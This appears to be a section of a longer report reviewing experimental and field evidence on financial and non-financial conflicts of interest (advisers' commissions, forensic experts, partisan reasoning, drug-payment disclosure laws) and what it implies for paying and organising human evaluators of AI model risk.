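Researchers have made comparisons of this kind using investments, consumer goods and criminal case files instead of AI test results. In some, they assigned stakes at random, so that optimists were no more likely to receive one. In others, they removed a payment or never tied it to the answer, and checked whether people were still biased. These experiments are the closest laboratory evidence on whether paying evaluators in cash would make their judgments more accurate.

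### Knowing about the money before seeing the evidence

Removing a stake is more valuable if the stake changes how people read the evidence and not only what they say about it, because a company could perhaps catch misreporting by checking reports against the evidence. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) tested whether a stake changes how people read evidence. They asked advisers to recommend one of two investments and offered a commission for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned about the commission before they examined the investments, and others learned about it afterward.

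Both groups had the same reason to mislead their clients, but the advisers who knew about the commission from the start gave more biased advice. They could talk themselves into liking the lucrative investment while they were evaluating it. The others learned about the commission after they had formed an opinion, so some of them could earn it only by knowingly contradicting that opinion.

An evaluator who owns shares in an AI company knows about them before seeing any test results. Disclosing the shares leaves the evaluator reading the results as a shareholder, which favors removing the shares instead. If the company buys them out after the tests but before the report, the purchase takes away a reason to shade the report, but the evaluator may already have interpreted the results too favorably. The company would do better to complete the purchase before testing begins.

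### How ownership changes beliefs

In *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* (2021), Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas found that people react more strongly to news about a good they own than to the same news about one they don't. Owners are more optimistic than non-owners after good news but more pessimistic after bad news.

In the main experiment, which Hartzmark and colleagues described in a 2019 draft, online participants had the equivalent of $2 to spend on shares in three of six experimental goods. The goods looked identical at the start, so the choice was in effect random. A version in which the researchers picked the goods gave similar results. In each of 15 rounds, the price of each good rose by 6 percent or fell by 5 percent. Each good had its own fixed chance of rising, which participants had to estimate every round. They could earn $1 for an estimate close to the truth, plus whatever their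 shares were worth at the end.

There is a correct way to make this estimate. If someone starts out thinking that every possible chance is equally likely, and then sees u rises and d falls, their estimate of the chance of another rise should be

(u + 1) / (u + d + 2).

After seven rises and three falls, that is 8/12, or 67 percent. The order of the rises and falls makes no difference.

Participants came close to this kind of reasoning for goods they didn't own, but gave too much weight to the most recent price changes for goods they did. After a good had gained more than 20 percent, owners' estimates of the chance that it would rise were 5.2 percentage points higher than non-owners' estimates. After a good had lost value, owners' estimates were 1.9 points lower. Between those levels, ownership made no clear difference. These figures come from 410 of the 598 people who finished, because the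 researchers left out those whose estimates didn't clearly follow prices. Including everyone gave the same pattern with more noise.

The same thing happened with a real product. When people had no information about the quality of a phone-charging battery, those who owned one wanted an average of $34.47 to sell it, while those who didn't would pay only $28.93. The $5.54 gap roughly doubled when both groups saw five-star customer ratings and disappeared when the ratings were poor.

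These results support removing equity, since the non-owners judged better. But they don't fit the usual argument for removal, that shareholders see what they want to see. If that were the only effect, owners would have stayed too optimistic after bad news. The results suggest instead that an evaluator who holds shares might overreact to an alarming test result.

I would not expect this to happen reliably at an AI company, for two reasons. A 5 percent fall in price is unambiguous, whereas an evaluator can often find an innocent explanation for a worrying answer from a model. It is also unclear which results a shareholder would count as bad news. If a model can break into a computer network, the company may have to delay its release, but the result also suggests that the model is very good at programming, which customers will pay for.

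Hartzmark and colleagues traced the overreaction to attention. Participants who were asked only about goods they didn't own overreacted to news about those goods much as owners had. A tester who sells their shares will still spend every working day studying the company's models, so the sale might not correct this error.

### Beliefs that outlast the holding

In a larger experiment, reported in *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) gave randomly chosen Israeli voters financial assets before the 2015 election and followed them after their investments had ended. Those who received assets became more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process with the Palestinians.

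According to a 2018 version of their paper, Jha and Shayo assigned 1,036 Jewish Israeli voters to receive assets and 309 to a control group. The assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian stocks and were initially worth about $50 or $100. Each week, participants could trade up to a tenth of their holdings, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision. The researchers asked about politics in separate, anonymous surveys, and almost no participants guessed that the study was related to the election.

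In the control group, 36 percent voted for parties skeptical of peace negotiations and 25 percent for parties that wanted to restart them. Among voters who received assets, the share voting for the skeptical parties was 4 to 5 percentage points lower, and the share voting for parties that wanted to restart negotiations was 4 to 6 points higher. These voters also became more willing to accept major concessions for peace and predicted that an agreement would do more for Israel's economy.

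Peace initiatives tend to raise stock prices in the region, which gave people who would still hold their assets after the election a financial reason to vote for peace. About a third of those assigned assets had a redemption date just before the election, so the result could not change what they received, yet the effect on their votes was at least as strong. Voting intentions were still different a year later. Jha and Shayo concluded that following the market had led people to reconsider the economic risks of conflict.

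Something similar could happen to an AI company's employees. Someone who has held shares for years has probably read a lot about the company's revenue and competitors, and may have come to see a delayed release mainly as a commercial setback. Selling the shares wouldn't make them forget any of this. The outlook they developed as shareholders might even be more accurate in some respects. The same may be true of the Israeli voters, since nobody can say which vote was correct.

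The experiment is weaker evidence that removing a financial stake fails in cases where money directly distorts a judgment. One vote has almost no chance of changing an election, so even the people who still held assets had little financial reason to vote differently. An evaluator's report is much more likely to affect the company's share price.

Assets worth $50 had almost as much effect as assets worth $100. In Crawford and Sobel's model, halving a conflict of interest makes advice more precise. But if holding any shares at all changes what employees pay attention to, a company that halves an evaluator's equity may gain less than the model predicts.

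### When the bonus ends

*Persistent bias in advice-giving* (Chen and Gesche, 2016) reports the experiment that most resembles a switch to cash pay. Advisers knew the possible payouts and odds of three gambles and recommended one to a client who knew neither. One of the gambles, Option A, was so risky that only someone who enjoyed risk should have wanted it. Some advisers could earn a small bonus by recommending it, and a control group could not.

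The advisers then chose a gamble for themselves, with no bonus for choosing option A. Finally, they advised a second client, again with no bonus. Chen and Gesche, in *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice*, a summary for an Oxford law blog, gave these results:

| Share choosing or recommending option A | Advisers offered the bonus at first | Advisers never offered it |
| --- | --- | --- |
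| Advice to the first client | More than half | Almost none |
| Own choice | Almost three times the control group's share | Slightly under 10% |
| Advice to the second client | 30% | Almost none |

The figures differ between versions of the study, so the 30 percent is best treated as approximate. In the latest version, revised in October 2017, Chen and Gesche report that advisers who had been offered the bonus chose the risky option and recommended it again "up to six times more often" than the control group.

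Chen and Gesche's explanation is that changing one's advice can be embarrassing, even in private. Suppose an adviser recommends option A for the bonus, and then has to advise someone else without one. If the adviser now recommends a safer gamble, the obvious conclusion is that the bonus led to the earlier recommendation. People who dislike seeing themselves as corruptible can avoid this conclusion by deciding that option A really is better. They then recommend it again without guilt, and some take the gamble themselves.

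The bonus may instead have made option A more prominent, or advisers may have repeated their previous answer to save effort. Saving effort seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, because advisers who picked option A for themselves took on a risk that most people would avoid. But picking it may have strengthened the effect on the second client, because an adviser who had just taken the gamble would have looked inconsistent recommending something else. Advisers who went directly from one client to the next might have found it easier to change their recommendation.

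Removing the bonus partly worked, though these results are often treated as a reason for pessimism about removal. The share recommending option A fell from more than half to about 30 percent as soon as the bonus ended. Almost nobody in the control group recommended option A, so removal eliminated at least two fifths of the bias, or at least three fifths if the true figure for the second client was 20 percent.

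A little over a quarter of the advisers offered the bonus chose option A for themselves, so many of those who had recommended it to the first client must have been recommending something they didn't want. Once the bonus ended, the share recommending option A was close to the share who had chosen it for themselves. This is what one would expect if ending the bonus stopped advisers from knowingly giving bad advice but didn't change the minds of those who had persuaded themselves that option A was better. However, only the group totals match, and the advisers who still recommended option A may not be the ones who had chosen it for themselves.

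In the earlier example, the tester would have put a risk at 10 percent without shares, but believed it was 6 percent and reported 4 percent. If removing the payment worked the same way for this tester, selling the shares would quickly raise the report to 6 percent. Any further rise toward 10 percent would depend on whether the tester could reconsider the belief.

### Taking a side when the pay is the same

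People may favor whoever hired them even if they have never had a financial reason to prefer one answer. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested this with professionals who, like AI evaluators, estimate danger. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense.

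The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that the researchers offered 118 experienced forensic experts a two-day workshop on tests for evaluating sexually violent offenders, in return for a promise to do paid consulting. Each expert who took part then scored four offenders using two standard risk-assessment tools.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous than experts who thought they were working for the defense did, by as much as 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73 percent of the time. Murrie and colleagues compared the two sides with each other, so the result doesn't show which side was closer to the truth.

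The experts' fee didn't depend on their scores, but money may still have influenced them, because an expert who pleases a lawyer may hope to be hired again. Outside firms that test AI models for a fee have the same reason to please the company, even if they own none of its shares. Removing equity would leave this motive in place, along with any concern employees have about promotion or keeping their jobs.

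The bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two tools, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. This suggests that giving evaluators less room for interpretation would reduce bias whether or not they own shares. Two evaluators should agree fairly closely on how many of 100 hacking tasks a model completed, but they could easily disagree about whether its chemistry advice would have made a real difference to someone building a weapon. However, the second kind of question is often more important, and a company that relied only on easily scored tests might miss the danger altogether.

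Having to argue for a position can also change what people believe. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organizers randomly assign experienced debaters to argue for or against a motion. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted toward the side they had to defend, and they became more confident in that side's position.

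The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of debate with the other side. It also persisted when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger, which suggests that paying evaluators for accuracy may not correct their beliefs. The debaters stood to gain from being convincing because they wanted to win, but nobody paid them to reach a particular conclusion, and they hadn't chosen their side.

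At an AI company, the person who estimates a model's risk may also have to write the argument that it is safe enough to release. If evaluators respond as debaters do, writing that argument could make them more optimistic. Paying them in cash instead of equity would not reduce this effect, but the company could reduce it by having someone else write the argument and by recording the evaluators' estimates before they read it.

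### New hires and veterans

The experiments suggest that paying evaluators in cash instead of equity would work better for new hires who have never held equity than for employees who give it up after years at the company. The new hires have not interpreted earlier results while owning shares, and they have no past advice to defend. Proposals to pay evaluators in cash rarely distinguish between the two groups.

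A veteran employee may have approved several models while holding millions of dollars in shares. If they began estimating higher risks soon after selling, both they and their colleagues might wonder whether the shares had influenced the earlier approvals. Chen and Gesche expected such doubts to slow the effect of real bans on commissions, such as Britain's, because many advisers had earned commissions throughout their careers. Their experiment involved only one small bonus, so it can't show whether years of payment would make the bias more persistent.

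Veterans at AI companies do have a better excuse for changing their judgments than the advisers had. The second client faced the same three gambles as the first, so an adviser had no good reason to give for changing the recommendation. Each new AI model is different from the last, and an evaluator can attribute a more worried estimate to the model's greater capability or to better tests, without admitting that an earlier estimate was wrong. A company could make this easier by introducing new tests at the same time as cash pay.

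Equity may also threaten self-image less than a commission. The advisers in the experiment earned their bonus by recommending one particular gamble, whereas AI companies give shares to nearly everyone, whatever they conclude. An evaluator who sees the shares as ordinary pay may find it easier to admit a past mistake, because the mistake wouldn't feel like taking a bribe. But someone who has always insisted that the shares made no difference would have a reason not to change their estimates after selling the shares.

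New hires have other weaknesses besides inexperience and the self-selection of optimists. They learn the job from veterans and could pick up the same habits of interpretation without ever owning a share. They would also be subject to the loyalty that affected the forensic experts, who had only just started working for their side.

A company could have veterans design the tests and explain the technical meaning of the results, while newcomers paid in cash estimate the risk. To keep the newcomers from adopting the veterans' view, it could ask them to write down an initial estimate before the two groups discuss the results. If a veteran has to make the estimate, the company should at least avoid asking them to reassess a model they have already approved, since that is when changing their mind would be most embarrassing.

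## Experiments on group identity and the reading of evidence

The forensic experts favored a side they had only just joined, but an AI company's evaluators have usually worked with their colleagues for years. If attachment to those colleagues affects how evaluators read test results, neither disclosing their equity nor buying it out would correct the error. Most experiments on this kind of bias involve political parties, because researchers can easily find thousands of members of opposing parties.

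### Why a wrong belief can be convenient

Motivated reasoning can serve a person's standing in a group, or their self-image, instead of their income. This is called identity-protective reasoning, and Dan Kahan, a legal scholar at Yale, is its best-known theorist. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) explain it by what each person stands to lose. A voter who is wrong about climate change loses almost nothing, because one person's votes and purchases are too few to affect the climate. But if friends and coworkers treat opinions about the climate as a sign of loyalty, a voter who disagrees with them could lose their trust, and perhaps a job. Each person therefore benefits from believing what the group believes, even though everyone suffers if public policy rests on a mistake.

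Kahan thinks this happens only when a person's answer to a factual question has become a sign of group membership, which is rare. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work or whether cell phones cause cancer. The theory also doesn't require people to care much about politics. In *“Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm” (PMRP)*, on the website of his Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan wrote that few people define themselves by ideology. He uses political outlook as a rough indicator of the groups people do have ties to.

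Colleagues are such a group, but the argument that a wrong belief does its holder little harm fits some evaluators better than others. A junior tester whose report has a one-in-a-hundred chance of stopping a release is in nearly the same position as the voter, if the tester counts only personal losses. A tester who also cares about strangers has a strong reason to be right, because even a 1 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe matters a lot. For a chief executive whose own estimate decides the matter, a wrong belief has serious consequences. Leaders may still protect their identity when they read evidence, but Kahan's account of why this would be in their interest fits them less well.

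### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan and three colleagues tested the theory on 1,111 American adults in 2013. Each person saw a table of four numbers giving the results of a made-up study. Some saw a trial of a new skin cream and had to say whether the results showed that people who used it were more likely to get better or worse. Others saw a comparison of cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not, and had to say whether the results showed that crime was more likely to rise or fall after a ban.

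Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, give the numbers. In one version they look like this, except that participants did not see the last column:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Crime rose in about three times as many of the cities with a ban as it fell in. It also rose in twice as many cities with a ban as without one. Either comparison suggests that the ban increased crime, but the first ignores the cities without a ban and the second ignores how many cities were in each group. The right comparison is between two proportions:

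223 / (223 + 75) = 0.75 and 107 / (107 + 21) = 0.84.

Crime was less likely to rise where there was a ban, so this table supports the ban. Kahan and his colleagues kept the numbers and swapped the two column headings to make a table that supported the opposite conclusion. They did the same with the skin cream.

Fifty-nine percent of participants got the problem wrong, which is worse than guessing. Participants also took a test of numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully. On the skin cream version, 48 percent of the more numerate half answered correctly, and only the top tenth of scorers reached 75 percent. On the gun control version, 57 percent of the top tenth answered correctly.

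People's politics made no difference to how they read the skin-cream data, but did affect how they read the gun-control data. Liberal Democrats did better when the table showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better when it showed that the ban increased crime. Kahan and his colleagues then estimated how much more likely a highly numerate person (seven of the nine test questions right) was to read the table correctly than a less numerate one (three right).

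| Participant | Correct answer | Advantage of high numeracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal Democrat | Ban reduced crime | 32 points |
| Conservative Republican | Ban increased crime | 21 points |
| Liberal Democrat | Ban increased crime | 11 points |
| Conservative Republican | Ban reduced crime | 3 points |

The last two figures are within the margin of error of zero. Numeracy clearly helped partisans only when the correct answer suited their side. As a result, highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their side than when it didn't, compared with 25 points for less numerate partisans.

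Kahan attributes this to people rationing their effort. Even a good mathematician stops after a quick glance at the table if it gives a pleasing answer. If the answer is unpleasant, the mathematician looks for a flaw and works out the proportions, which someone with weaker skills can't do. If he is right, better-qualified staff at AI companies, whose evaluators are among the most numerate people, would be better at explaining away an alarming result, and more training would not help. But the difference between the 45-point and 25-point gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could be quite small.

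### Whether the numeracy result holds up

Attempts to repeat the experiment soon produced conflicting results. Ballarini and Sloman, in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (2017), found that people read data in a way that suited their politics, but did not find that more numerate people did so more. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website (2017) disputed whether their study was a convincing replication. Kahan and Ellen Peters repeated the experiment on a new sample and got their original result. They argued that other replications had failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative.

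Nurse and Grant (2019), in *I’ll See It When I Believe It*, reproduced the effect in Australia using data on the risks of climate change. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2021), in *The role of motivated science reception and numeracy*, asked 417 Americans to evaluate two fictitious studies of mask mandates in schools, and found less bias among the more numerate. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, a 2022 study of 1,114 people, Democrats and Republicans read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and hydroxychloroquine almost equally well. This result is a problem for the whole theory, not only the part about numeracy, because few factual questions were more closely tied to party membership during the pandemic.

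To address the complaint about samples, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 people from a panel representing the American population, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was representative enough. They preregistered their analysis, used the original study's numbers, and added health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation to the original topic of gun control.

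People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy improved their accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not it did. On gun control, the bias seemed larger among the less numerate half, who were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, while the more numerate half showed no clear difference.

McKenna and Dunning (2024), in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, reached the same conclusion in three studies with 2,799 people, and looked at the reasons people gave for their answers. When the right answer was a welcome one, people who gave it had usually relied on some convenient feature of the table that happened to point to it, rather than working out the proportions. Finding such a feature takes no skill with numbers, which explains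 why the bias doesn't depend on numeracy. Training in statistics did not reduce the bias either.

The claim that skill makes people more biased is now hard to defend, because the large studies since 2022 mostly contradict it, and the most representative one does so clearly. This research therefore gives an AI company no reason to distrust its most able evaluators in particular. The company still has to expect some bias from all of them, and McKenna and Dunning's result suggests checking their arguments as well as their conclusions. A reviewer who checks only whether a conclusion seems plausible will miss a bad argument behind it, and the same evaluator may use an equally bad argument to dismiss a real danger in the next model.

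Yu and Opfer gave 1,000 adults the same problem twice, once as a table and once as a pair of equally long lines, one for each group, with the two outcomes shaded in different colors. Accuracy was 75 percent higher with the lines. The improvement was about the same whether the problem concerned skin cream or gun control, and whether the answer was welcome or unwelcome, so the lines seem to have made the problem easier for everyone rather than making partisans fairer. Clearer displays could still help evaluators avoid misreading results.

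### Different starting beliefs

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object to the usual experiments on the grounds that two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either wanting a particular answer. Researchers can randomly assign the table a person sees, but not the person's political party. Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs about guns, and a person who trusts those beliefs will use them to interpret a confusing table.

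Some invented numbers show how. Suppose a woman thinks it 80 percent likely that a ban reduces crime, and expects a study to find whatever is true. At a glance, the table seems to show that the ban increased crime, but she knows that her first impression of such tables is right only 70 percent of the time. The probability that the table really shows a reduction is then

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

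Her best answer is still that the ban reduced crime. A man who starts with the opposite belief and has the same first impression would put the probability of a reduction at about 10 percent. They give opposite answers even though both are only trying to be right.

Better numerical skills should bring their conclusions closer together. If her first impressions of the table were right 90 percent of the time, her confidence in her original belief would fall to 31 percent, and she would accept what the table seemed to show. But skill may not have this effect if numerate people also hold firmer beliefs. If she had started out 95 percent confident, the same accuracy would leave her 68 percent confident. Kahan's original pattern could therefore have arisen without any concern for identity.

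In the 2019 review *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, James Druckman and Mary McGrath made the related argument that the evidence fits equally well with people who want accurate beliefs but disagree about which sources are credible. In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, the philosophers Kathrin Glüer-Pagin and Levi Spectre asked whether the mechanism Kahan describes involves motivation at all.

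When Stagnaro and colleagues measured people's starting beliefs and adjusted for them, the advantage of a politically welcome answer fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. That suggests that identity matters in its own right, but a short question about a policy is a crude measure of a person's beliefs about it, and some of the remaining 8.1 points may reflect beliefs it missed. Yu and Opfer's results point instead to starting beliefs. They reproduced Kahan's numeracy effect when they sorted people by their earlier opinion of gun control, but not when they sorted them by political identity.

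The economist Michael Thaler designed a neater test that controls for participants' starting beliefs. Participants answer a factual question on a political topic, such as crime or immigration, with a number that they think the true answer is equally likely to be above or below. They then receive a message saying that the true answer is higher or lower than their number, and have to judge whether it came from a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies.

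Participants named the midpoint of their beliefs, so they considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely to be true. Truthful and lying sources were therefore each as likely to send one message as the other, and the message gave no clue to which source had sent it, whatever the participant believed beforehand. But across a range of topics, people trusted the source more when the message favored their party. The test depends on people naming the true midpoint of their beliefs, which is not easy, but it is the best evidence here that some of the bias is motivated.

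The objection still matters for AI companies. An evaluator who has seen several alarming test results turn out to be harmless can reasonably expect the same of the next one, while an outside critic who has studied other technologies that went wrong can reasonably expect the opposite. Their disagreement doesn't prove that either is protecting anything, and selling their shares would not change the evaluator's mind. On the other hand, the evaluator may have judged those earlier results harmless because they were already reading them as a shareholder and a loyal colleague, so a starting belief that looks honest may itself come from earlier motivated reasoning.

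### Paying people to be right

People sometimes say things about politics that they don't believe. A Democrat who suspects that unemployment fell under a Republican president may tell a pollster that it rose, to support their own party. Political scientists call this cheerleading, and they can detect it by paying for correct answers, since people who know the truth will then usually give it.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues offered people small payments for correct answers and for admitting "don't know". The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Markus Prior and colleagues published similar results the same year, using questions about the economy. According to Pacific Standard's *Democrats and Republicans Are Full of It*, people's responses to the payments also suggested that a surprising number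 knew how little they knew.

Payment had a smaller effect on judgments about news. Rathje and colleagues, in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), paid Americans for correctly judging whether political headlines were true or false. In four experiments with 3,364 people, the payments reduced partisan bias by about 30 percent, mostly because people became more willing to believe true headlines that suited the other party. When the researchers instead paid people to identify headlines that their political allies would like, the participants judged the truth of headlines less accurately.

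These results suggest that part of the partisan gap is in what people report, not what they believe. But payment can also make people think harder, so a narrower gap doesn't prove that they knew the answer all along. The timing of the offer helps separate these two effects, because payment offered after people have read the evidence can change only how they report it, while payment offered beforehand can also change how they read it.

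In *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022) gave 3,050 Americans a version of Kahan's table about mask mandates and told two thirds of them beforehand that they would earn $1 for reading it correctly. The offer did not make people more accurate overall. The table below shows the researchers' estimates of the share who answered correctly.

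| | Unwelcome data | Welcome data | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less numerate, unpaid | 41% | 45% | 4 points |
| More numerate, unpaid | 34% | 49% | 15 points |
| Less numerate, paid | 40% | 39% | −1 point |
| More numerate, paid | 40% | 49% | 9 points |

The gap narrowed by 5 or 6 points in both groups, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance. The results also give Kahan some support. The gap was wider among more numerate people, and this difference was statistically clear among those who received the offer. In an unplanned analysis, Chung and colleagues found that payment reduced the bias among conservatives but increased it among the more numerate liberals.

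Small payments for accuracy seem to reduce bias when people already know the answer, or know that they don't, but seem to do much less when people have to work the answer out. This is consistent with the finding that debaters stayed biased even when researchers multiplied the reward for accuracy by ten. Evaluating an AI model is mostly a matter of working the answer out.

An accuracy bonus could still improve what evaluators report. It wouldn't have to be enormous for junior testers, whose expected loss from raising an alarm is small. But like fines for bad advice, it would work only on questions that someone can later answer. The payments for "don't know" suggest a cheaper improvement. If a company treats "our tests can't settle this" as a respectable finding, evaluators have less reason to offer reassurance when they don't know the answer.

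### From parties to employers

Two differences suggest that group identity distorts judgment less at work than in politics. People choose a job more deliberately than their politics, and can leave a company more easily than the political side they grew up on. Employees also learn fairly often that they were wrong, for instance when customers find a fault that testers missed. But employees see their colleagues every day and depend on them for promotion, whereas most voters could keep an unpopular opinion to themselves. AI company staff have described such pressures.

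The closest evidence comes from auditors, who are supposed to judge a client's accounts independently. In a survey published in 2007, Michael Bamber and Venkataraman Iyer found that auditors often identified with their clients, and that those who did so more strongly were more likely to give way to the client's preferred accounting. More experienced auditors, and those who identified more strongly with their profession, were less likely to give way. A survey can't establish that identification caused the difference, because an auditor who finds a client's accounts reasonable may come to identify with the client for that reason.

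If professional identity protects judgment, AI evaluators have less of that protection than auditors, who have had more than a century to build licensing exams, shared standards and a professional reputation separate from any client's. An AI evaluator whose friends, mentors and future employers are all in the same few companies has fewer people to turn to whose respect doesn't depend on those companies' success.

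Equity pushes everyone toward release, but the bias from group identity can go either way, depending on what the group admires. At a company where people admire those who ship models quickly, an evaluator who raises an alarm could seem disloyal. Where people admire caution, raising an alarm might improve the evaluator's standing, so the evaluator might be tempted to exaggerate the risk.

When a whole team shares a bias, a majority vote can widen it. Suppose each of nine evaluators has a 69 percent chance of reading a result correctly when it is good news for the company and a 60 percent chance when it is bad news, a gap close to the one Stagnaro and colleagues found between partisans. If they read the result independently and go with the majority, the team will be right 89 percent of the time about good news and 73 percent about bad news. The vote makes the team more accurate than any one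 member, but it also widens the gap from 9 points to 16. Adding a few people with different loyalties would close the gap faster than adding people with the same ones.

Critics of AI companies, an obvious source of such people, have group identities too. Someone who has warned for years that AI is dangerous may lose standing, friends and invitations to speak by concluding that a new model is harmless. Few critics own shares in AI companies, so a shareholding register would make them look impartial. A company that replaced its equity-holding evaluators with committed critics on cash salaries might exchange one bias for another. It would do better to include both groups and have them agree, before testing, on which results would change their minds.

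### Whether loyalty counts as a conflict of interest

If loyalty and reputation can bias a judgment as money does, there is a case for requiring people to disclose them as conflicts of interest. Medical researchers have debated this for years. Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy argued in 2016 that having a non-financial interest is not the same as having a conflict of interest, because everyone has beliefs, friends and ambitions and nobody can give them up as they could give up a payment. They warned that if everything counts as a conflict, financial conflicts get overlooked, even though they are the ones institutions can most easily address.

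Miriam Wiersma, Ian Kerridge and Wendy Lipworth argued in 2018 that it is dangerous to neglect non-financial conflicts of interest, because they can do as much harm as financial ones and are often hard to separate from them. A scientist's reputation, for example, brings grants and jobs. An AI evaluator's loyalty to the company is also hard to separate from their equity, because the shares partly reward them for belonging and partly give them a reason to want to.

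Wiersma and her colleagues are right by the definition of a conflict of interest used here, which isn't limited to money, because an evaluator who would lose friends by raising an alarm has a conflict. But Bero and Grundy make the stronger practical argument. A company can verify and buy out a shareholding, but not loyalty. A rule requiring evaluators to declare their beliefs would also be easy to abuse, since a company could dismiss a worried evaluator as having a declared interest in finding danger.

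Some non-financial ties, though, are as definite as a shareholding, and people can disclose them without describing their state of mind. Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president is one. Others are a past job at the company, a close collaborator on the team that built the model, and a published prediction that the model would be safe or dangerous. When an attachment is vaguer, a company can choose evaluators who don't all share it.

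## Field evidence from medicine, finance, environmental auditing and spaceflight

Most of the experiments so far lasted an hour or two and involved a few dollars. Doctors, auditors, stock analysts and engineers can have conflicts of interest for their whole careers, and governments and employers have tried both disclosing and removing some of these conflicts. The effects are hard to isolate because a new law or policy usually changes several things at once. Researchers can also rarely check whether a real judgment was right, so many measure only whether people behaved differently.

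Much of the medical evidence comes from difference-in-differences studies. Researchers take the change among people who came under a new rule and subtract the change among similar people who did not. The second change is their estimate of how much the first group would have changed without the rule.

### Public registers of drug-company payments

American drug companies buy doctors meals and pay them to give talks or consult. Since 2013, the federal Physician Payments Sunshine Act has required companies to report payments of about $10 or more, which the government publishes in an online register, Open Payments. If disclosure made doctors less biased, one might expect them to prescribe fewer expensive branded drugs and more generic ones.

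The most favorable evidence comes from Massachusetts, which introduced its own disclosure law in 2009. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) compared doctors in counties along the state's border with doctors just across it. According to INFORMS's *Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* (2020), prescriptions fell by 46 to 54 percent for branded statins, 50 to 56 percent for branded antidepressants and 31 to 32 percent for branded antipsychotics.

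Prescriptions of generic drugs in the same classes also fell, by 25 to 33 percent, so doctors were prescribing less overall, not just switching to cheaper drugs. The researchers guessed that doctors had become more careful about over-diagnosis. But some patients may have gone without a drug they needed, and prescription counts can't show which happened more often.

Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, found a smaller effect among 5,730 doctors in five states. Their appendix, *Regulating Conflicts of Interest through Public Disclosure*, gives averages that show how the method works. For drugs with data in every month of the study, the average Massachusetts doctor wrote 1.01 prescriptions a month for each branded drug before the law and 0.94 afterward. In the other states, the average rose from 0.85 to 0.91. The estimated effect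 is therefore

(0.94 − 1.01) − (0.91 − 0.85) = −0.13.

That is about 12 percent below the 1.07 that Massachusetts doctors would have written if they had followed the trend elsewhere. In Chao and Larkin's main model, which covers more drugs and adjusts for differences between doctors, branded prescriptions fell by 20 percent and all prescriptions by 6.4 percent. When they leave generic drugs out of the comparison, the fall in branded prescriptions is about 14 percent.

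Doctors began to change their behavior before the state released any data, so they can't have been responding to patients who had looked them up. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors changed the payments they took and the drugs they prescribed to avoid appearing biased. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, disclosure similarly worked by leading advisers to decline conflicts of interest.

However, *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) notes that besides requiring disclosure, the Massachusetts law banned gifts, restricted meals until an amendment in 2012, and made companies train their staff and audit their own compliance. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $5,000. The best field evidence for disclosure therefore comes from a law that also removed some of the payments.

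Other states' laws don't separate the effects of the two remedies well either. According to Cheng and colleagues, earlier researchers found negligible effects on branded prescribing in Maine and West Virginia, but those states published only combined totals. A patient in West Virginia could not have learned what a particular doctor received, so the result is weak evidence about a register that names people.

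*Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026) describes a study by King and Bearman of 189 million psychiatric prescriptions. In states that banned gifts, the market shares of new drugs were 39 to 83 percent lower than in states without marketing rules, and disclosure had a significantly smaller effect than bans. But the states with bans also had the most thorough disclosure rules, which may explain part of the difference.

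The federal register of payments to physicians offers a cleaner test because it added disclosure without banning anything. *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's physician payments sunshine act* (Li, Wu and colleagues) examined statin prescriptions from 2011 to 2015, using doctors in Massachusetts and Vermont as the control group because their states already had disclosure laws. Studies of this period linked the register to less prescribing of branded drugs, but only for certain drugs and areas.

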